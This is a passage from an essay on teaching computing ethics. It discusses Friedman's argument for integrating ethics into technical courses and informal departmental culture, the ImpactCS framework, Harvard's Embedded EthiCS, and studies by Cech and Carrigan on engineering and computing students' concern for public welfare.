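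Gotterbarn's library database shows how the grid applies to privacy. At the individual level, a borrower may avoid a book on an embarrassing illness. At the organisational level, the library has to decide which staff can see loan records and how long to keep them. At the national level, laws may govern when the police can ask for them. The technical dimension is the design of the record, where a small change such as storing a count instead of a name removes much of the difficulty at the other levels. A student who looked only at the law or only at the code would probably miss this connection.

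Huff and Martin insisted that no level of analysis takes priority over the others and that even a short unit should show students how complex an apparently simple problem can be. They did not claim that their categories covered the whole field, and expected that only extensive use would show whether the categories needed revision. One risk of a grid is that teachers treat it as a checklist. The committee selected material by asking which topics, principles and skills are relevant to undergraduates in computer science.

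ImpactCS favoured both separate and integrated teaching. *Consequences of Computing* recommends that students practise social analysis in a course on ethical and social issues, in software design and in other suitable technical courses, and then apply it in the senior project to the setting in which people might use their product. One skill is interpreting the social context of a particular system, which the Mills students had to do for their library. Another is using empirical data to find out how people really use a technology, rather than how its designers intended. "Armchair analysis will not do", according to the framework, although students need not produce publishable social science. The Mills project, at least as Friedman described it, did not include this empirical work.

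The framework also strengthens the case for integration, because it shows where social material is already part of the technical curriculum. Even computer architecture has to deal with fault tolerance, the privacy of transmissions and risk assessment. Of the 12 concepts that *Computing Curricula 1991* lists as recurring in every area of computer science, *Consequences of Computing* links six to the social context, among them security and the consequences of trade-offs. Some of the links are looser than others. A teacher could spend a long time on "consistency and completeness", for example, without discussing people.

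To make this usable for busy lecturers, the committee next planned to collect practical materials and run a pilot seminar for computing faculty in 1996. In *A Framework for Implementing and Teaching the Social and Ethical Impact*, Martin, Huff and colleagues (1996), including Gotterbarn and Miller, set out the learning objectives as "knowledge units", the format that *Computing Curricula 1991* used for technical topics, and discussed ways of fitting them into the curriculum.

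### The return of integrated teaching

Not all departments took this up. Koldas (2021), in *Building an Ethical Sensibility*, interviewed Stacy Doore, who had just joined the computer science department at Colby College, Friedman's employer in the 1990s. Doore complained, much as Friedman had thirty years earlier, that computing ethics was usually missing from core technical courses and was often a stand-alone elective.

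Colby's magazine called Doore's new course the department's first in computing ethics. This may or may not be right, since it isn't clear what Friedman taught there. It could be true even if she taught a good deal of ethics, because computer science then shared a department with mathematics, and because she favoured teaching ethics within other courses, which leaves no course title in the catalogue. Ethics taught this way is also less likely to outlast the person who introduced it than a stand-alone course is, because a discussion in an algorithms class usually ends when its teacher leaves.

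Doore worked on both forms. In her course, students reviewed ethical frameworks, professional codes and case studies, and spent the semester researching one technology's ethical issues. She was also a principal investigator of the Computer Ethics Narratives project, which gave faculty materials for teaching ethics in their core courses. The Mozilla Foundation supported the project through its Responsible Computer Science Challenge.

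The best-known integrated programme of recent years is at Harvard. *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) describes how the university put ethical reasoning into existing computer science courses, partly to show students that they need to address ethical questions throughout their work, a reason Friedman would have recognised. Harvard addressed the staffing problem differently from Gotterbarn, by having ethics specialists and computing instructors design each short unit together. This is close to the team teaching that Friedman's group suggested in 1991, and it means neither side has to take on the other's expertise. But it costs more, and a small college may have no philosopher available.

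Stand-alone courses still exist. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) cites a survey that identified more than a hundred on technology ethics. Among technical subjects, the paper finds a growing literature on integration in artificial intelligence, data science and human-computer interaction. The effects on people are easy to see in most of these areas, so the pattern looks more like Winograd's selective approach than Miller's units everywhere. The paper argues for extending integration to the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what computers can compute and with what resources. It identifies five ways in which standard results in the subject can support ethical reasoning without new technical units. It encourages teachers to try the idea but does not test what students learn. Theory is a hard case for Friedman's position because its problems usually don't mention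 users, so if integration works there, it will probably work anywhere in the degree.

The professional societies now also ask for both forms. *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, the current model curriculum from the ACM, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a knowledge area called "Society, Ethics, and the Profession". This area includes 18 hours of material for every computer science student, up from about 11 in 1991. The curriculum places further units on the subject inside most of the technical areas.

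Researchers have also begun to fill the gap in evaluation. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) is an empirical study of short units of this kind, and *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) presents a test instrument, one of the things Friedman's group asked for in 1991. But a test of her claim would have to compare students taught ethics in a separate course with students taught it for the same number of hours within their technical courses. It would also have to measure what students do when nobody gives them a case to analyse, such as whether a student who finds blank times in the ambulance data asks why. Friedman's argument predicts a difference in that situation, though students from either group might analyse a case competently when an examiner presents one.

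## Ethics outside the syllabus

Friedman thought courses and design projects would not cover all of a student's education in computing. In her 1991 talk, she wanted faculty to also use the informal curriculum, such as the speakers a department pays for and the way professors answer students' questions, to broaden what students would later see as the practice of computing. Her worry about silence in a technical class also applies to a whole department, where students may decide that a question nobody raises is not part of the field.

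Leaving a subject out of a course doesn't always teach students something about it. They conclude nothing about cooking when an algorithms lecturer never mentions it. They can infer much from a subject's absence only if they had some reason to expect it, such as a lawsuit over an algorithm in that week's news. A professor who dismisses a student's question about the subject sends a clearer message than one who never thought to raise it, and Friedman's examples include both kinds of professor.

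### Five informal activities

Most of the email that computing departments sent their students in 1991 was technical or practical, with homework tips, announcements of new machines and directions for getting free software. Friedman thought it also carried "an implicit message" about what members of a computing community need to know. She suggested drawing students into RISKS, an online forum on the dangers of computer systems, and using messages to start arguments about current controversies. Her example was a product that the software company Lotus had proposed, which would have supplied marketing information about millions of Americans. She wanted students to discuss how the design of such software might violate people's privacy. The design mattered because Lotus planned to sell the data on compact discs and could not have removed anyone from a disc it had already sold.

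Teachers can do something similar in class when the news touches on the course material. Friedman proposed that teachers of an algorithms course discuss recent court decisions on whether inventors can patent algorithms. MIT, for instance, had held a US patent since 1983 on RSA, an encryption method that such a course might well cover, so a student could learn to program it without being free to sell the result. Friedman wanted these discussions to be short and occasional, and to come from the teacher's genuine interest in the issue. They take much less work than the planned units that Miller wanted throughout the curriculum, and a teacher can hold them without changing the syllabus.

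Mills usually included two or three talks on social topics in its annual computer science colloquium series. Friedman valued these talks because they gave faculty and students something in common to discuss, and because including them in such a visible series showed that the department took the topics seriously. Colloquia also reach professors, who do not take the department's courses.

Undergraduates and graduate students at Mills also joined discussions about who should have access to specialised computer equipment, and the faculty let them help decide within certain limits. According to Friedman, the students became keenly aware of how decisions could affect their peers and their sense of community. She thought departments could also involve students in policies on computer time, security, access to information and how the computer centre welcomes novices.

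Advising is the most personal of the five activities. A professor who hears a student's ethical concern can suggest that the student get back to technical work, or can ask how the concern bears on that work. Friedman described a student who wanted to go into robotics but did not want to help develop "smart" bombs. Friedman did not know of any non-military options, so she had no advice to offer. She did not disapprove of the student's concern, but the student may have found it hard to tell whether Friedman lacked information or did not care.

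Friedman admitted she might be overstating the importance of advising. All these examples come from her talk. She and Kahn probably kept the general idea in their 1994 article, if the sentence in Martin's abstract reflects its thesis.

### Why students should help to set the rules

For more detail on computing policy, Friedman referred her audience to her 1986 article on sharing out scarce school computers and her 1991 article, which took a "constructivist" approach to social and moral development.

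Constructivists hold that people build their understanding by acting on problems and revising ideas that fail, rather than simply absorbing what a teacher tells them. The psychologist Jean Piaget applied this idea to morality by watching children play marbles. Young children tended to treat the rules as fixed by some authority, while older ones saw them as agreements the players could change. Piaget thought cooperation among equals helped cause this shift, because children who have to reach an agreement must consider what the other players want. Kohlberg, whom Friedman cited in 1990, similarly thought that people's moral reasoning develops when they meet conflicts it cannot resolve.

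Suppose twelve pupils want to use three computers during a one-hour lunch break. If the rule is first come, first served, the same three confident pupils may take the machines every day. Equal shares would give each pupil 15 minutes, which may be plenty for a game but too little for a beginner trying to finish an essay. A teacher could settle the argument by announcing a reasonable rule, but on the constructivist view this would cut the lesson short, because the pupils would never have to work out why an equal division might be unfair.

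Friedman's 1990 paper on moral responsibility gives further reasons for letting students govern their own computer use. She wanted teachers to show students the consequences of actions at a computer, help them understand that people control the technology, clarify which of its rules are only conventions, and encourage them to watch for unexpected harm. A pupil who takes too long at a shared machine, for example, soon hears about the consequences from the next person in the queue. Friedman had used the approach with students from elementary school to graduate school. The 1993 paper by Kahn and Friedman also starts from human agency. Students exercise some of that agency when they make the rules for a machine instead of only following them.

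Others were interested in the same method. Jay Sivin and Ellen Bialo report one proposal in *Ethical Use of Information Technologies in Education*, which they wrote in 1992 for the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. Groups of pupils would take turns running a class bulletin board and e-mail system and deciding what people could do on it. Sivin and Bialo also describe a case, real or realistic, in which pupils used a bulletin board to distribute stolen telephone access codes and a virus that eventually crashed the system. Before reopening it, the teacher and the pupils in charge had to decide on rules, how to detect violations and what to do about them.

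The main doubt is whether these lessons carry over into professional work. Friedman expected students to meet some of the same issues later as computer professionals. But in a school computer room, a bad rule hurts classmates, who can complain. Professionals often design for strangers, and Friedman herself had named distance from the consequences as one reason responsible computing is difficult. A bulletin board that links several schools is closer to that situation than a queue for a shared machine is.

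### Concern for the public among engineering students

Erin Cech, a sociologist with a degree in electrical engineering, later studied what students take from the culture of their programmes. In *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), she examined how engineering students' beliefs about public welfare change during their education, whether their programmes emphasise such concerns, and whether the two are related. The students attended four US colleges. *Trained To Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier conference version, names them as MIT, UMass, Smith and Olin. The survey began in 2003, according to eCampus News' *Technology and a ‘culture of disengagement’* (2014), so it describes the engineering education of about twenty years ago.

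Cech followed 326 students from their first year to graduation, and some of them into work. She tracked how much importance they gave to four things:

- their professional and ethical responsibilities;
- understanding the consequences of technology;
- understanding how people use machines;
- social consciousness.

The students' concern for public welfare fell significantly during their degrees, and it did not return among those who took engineering jobs. The students also saw ethical and social issues, the policy implications of engineering, general education and writing as less central to their programmes than technical subjects such as basic mathematics and science. Cech called this a "culture of disengagement". Glessmer (2025), in a post on the study, points out that it looks at education from the students' side. Faculty may believe that they are teaching students to take public welfare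 seriously when the students are not learning to do so.

This is roughly what we would expect if Friedman's claim is right, and Cech found that students' commitments were related to what their programmes emphasised. In 2010 she called the relation causal and saw a "silver lining" in it, since programmes that can weaken students' concern should also be able to strengthen it. The causal claim is harder to establish than the decline. Students who already care about public welfare may be more likely to notice the ethical content of their programmes. Engineering students also grow older and start looking for jobs over the four years, which could change their priorities regardless of what they are taught. The decline was statistically significant, but not necessarily large.

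The comparison between colleges is more awkward for Friedman. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education* reports that the colleges differed in how strongly they emphasised social engagement, but their students' beliefs about public welfare differed little. The two colleges known for innovative teaching had results similar to those of the traditional programmes. Cech's explanation is that even colleges that set out to be different have to look legitimate to outsiders, including accrediting bodies. If this is right, the accreditation that helped get ethics into computing degrees may also limit how far a department can change its culture.

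Cech's result suggests that a few more talks and e-mails would have only a modest effect on students who get a different message from the rest of the profession. It doesn't show that informal activities are useless, because Cech did not test Friedman's five, and a college could emphasise social issues in its courses without changing its advising.

### Mentors and laboratories in computing

For *Yearning to Give Back*, Carrigan (2017) interviewed and observed 42 computer scientists and engineers, 38 of them women, at elite universities and companies over two years. Several described how a mentor or research group had shaped their idea of what the field was for.

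One doctoral student, whom Carrigan calls Shawna, worked with a professor of human-computer interaction on applications for disabled users. Her adviser in theory and algorithms resisted the project. The other members of her lab mostly ignored the human issues she raised and gave her an insulting nickname for raising them. Shawna could hardly have missed the message that accessibility was less important than algorithms, even though it wasn't taught in any course.

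Mentors could also have the opposite effect. Becca, an early-career programmer, thought computer science was "evil" until a faculty mentor showed her how people could use programming to make a difference. Sylvia, another doctoral student, worked with a public health department. Her mentor had told her that writing something up in a paper was not enough and that she needed to apply it.

Friedman thought that students work out their place in computing partly from how their advisers respond to them. But if constructivism is right, students also interpret what a department tells them and may reject it. Shawna said she took the nickname as a compliment and carried on, while another student might have dropped the project or left the field.

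Carrigan's interviews show how advising can work as Friedman feared and as she hoped, but not how often either happens. Most of the participants were women who had stayed in computing, and Carrigan chose them because they had to deal with both privilege and marginalisation. The study therefore provides little evidence about students who left, or about men who never felt any conflict between their social aims and their work.

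One of the stories also suggests that talking more about social purposes may not be enough. Lynn, a software developer, had built an eye-tracking application with a professor to help people with disabilities. Her professors liked the eye-controlled drawing program because it was exciting, but people lost interest when she raised practical accessibility problems. A company later used the application in marketing to find out where people look on a screen. A department could mention a project like this in every newsletter and still teach its students that the social purpose is mainly good publicity. Carrigan therefore wanted evidence that computing benefits society before anyone campaigned to advertise the benefits.

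### Willing staff, assessment and required teaching

Friedman's five suggestions are all voluntary, so they depend on willing staff. Experience with Kohlberg's "just community" schools, where students take part in democratic decisions, is discouraging. F. Clark Power worked on the approach with Kohlberg from 1975. In *Building Democratic Community*, he considers its benefits well established, including better moral development and fewer disciplinary problems, but reports that principals and teachers typically regard it as unrealistic. Power advocates the method, so his account of its benefits should be read with some caution, but he had little reason to exaggerate the resistance.

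Some of Friedman's activities need less goodwill than others. A department can reserve two places a year in its colloquium series, and the arrangement will outlast whoever suggested it. Friedman's failure with the robotics student came from a lack of information, and a list of civilian robotics employers would have helped even an adviser with no interest in ethics. The "genuine" classroom discussion is much harder to supply, because a teacher who is bored by the subject will show it. Sharing power over equipment is also harder, since someone has to give up some control. Schools may have legal reasons to keep it. Sivin and Bialo cite a warning that a school district might be liable for damage pupils caused through its computer network.

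Even staff who are unwilling to teach ethics have an informal curriculum. According to the National Institute of Justice report, every classroom and computer lab has one, made up of the rules students must follow and the teachers' behaviour, which students may imitate. The report also cites another 1990 study by Friedman, which suggested that some teachers would copy software illegally if they didn't have enough for their students. Such a teacher might hand pupils a pirated disk and then teach them to respect copyright. The report recommends that schools forbid copying and also find affordable ways to buy software.

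All this is difficult to assess, because a good conversation with an adviser produces no written work to grade. Grading the conversations might also spoil them, since students would have a reason to say what the adviser wanted to hear. A department could still assess itself by asking students, on arrival and at graduation, how important they think social questions are and how much the department seems to care about them, as Cech did. The department couldn't tell from the answers which activity had made a difference, but it could tell whether students were getting the message the faculty thought they were sending.

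A more serious danger is that informal activities could replace required teaching. A department under pressure to cover ethics could point to its colloquia and helpful advisers and drop the course. The students who came to the talks would probably be the ones who already cared, and the rest could graduate without ever having to analyse a case. Friedman did not propose this. She described the informal activities as a background that supports the formal curriculum, and called for "additional mechanisms" because she thought courses did not go far enough. Cech does not treat culture as a substitute for courses either. In *Training Watchdog Engineers* (2021), she argues that research-based courses can improve students' training in professional responsibility, and that employers and professional societies also have to promote it. The 1991 accreditation rule gave computing departments some protection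 against the substitution, because it required about one credit's worth of work and students seldom earn credit for listening to a visiting speaker.
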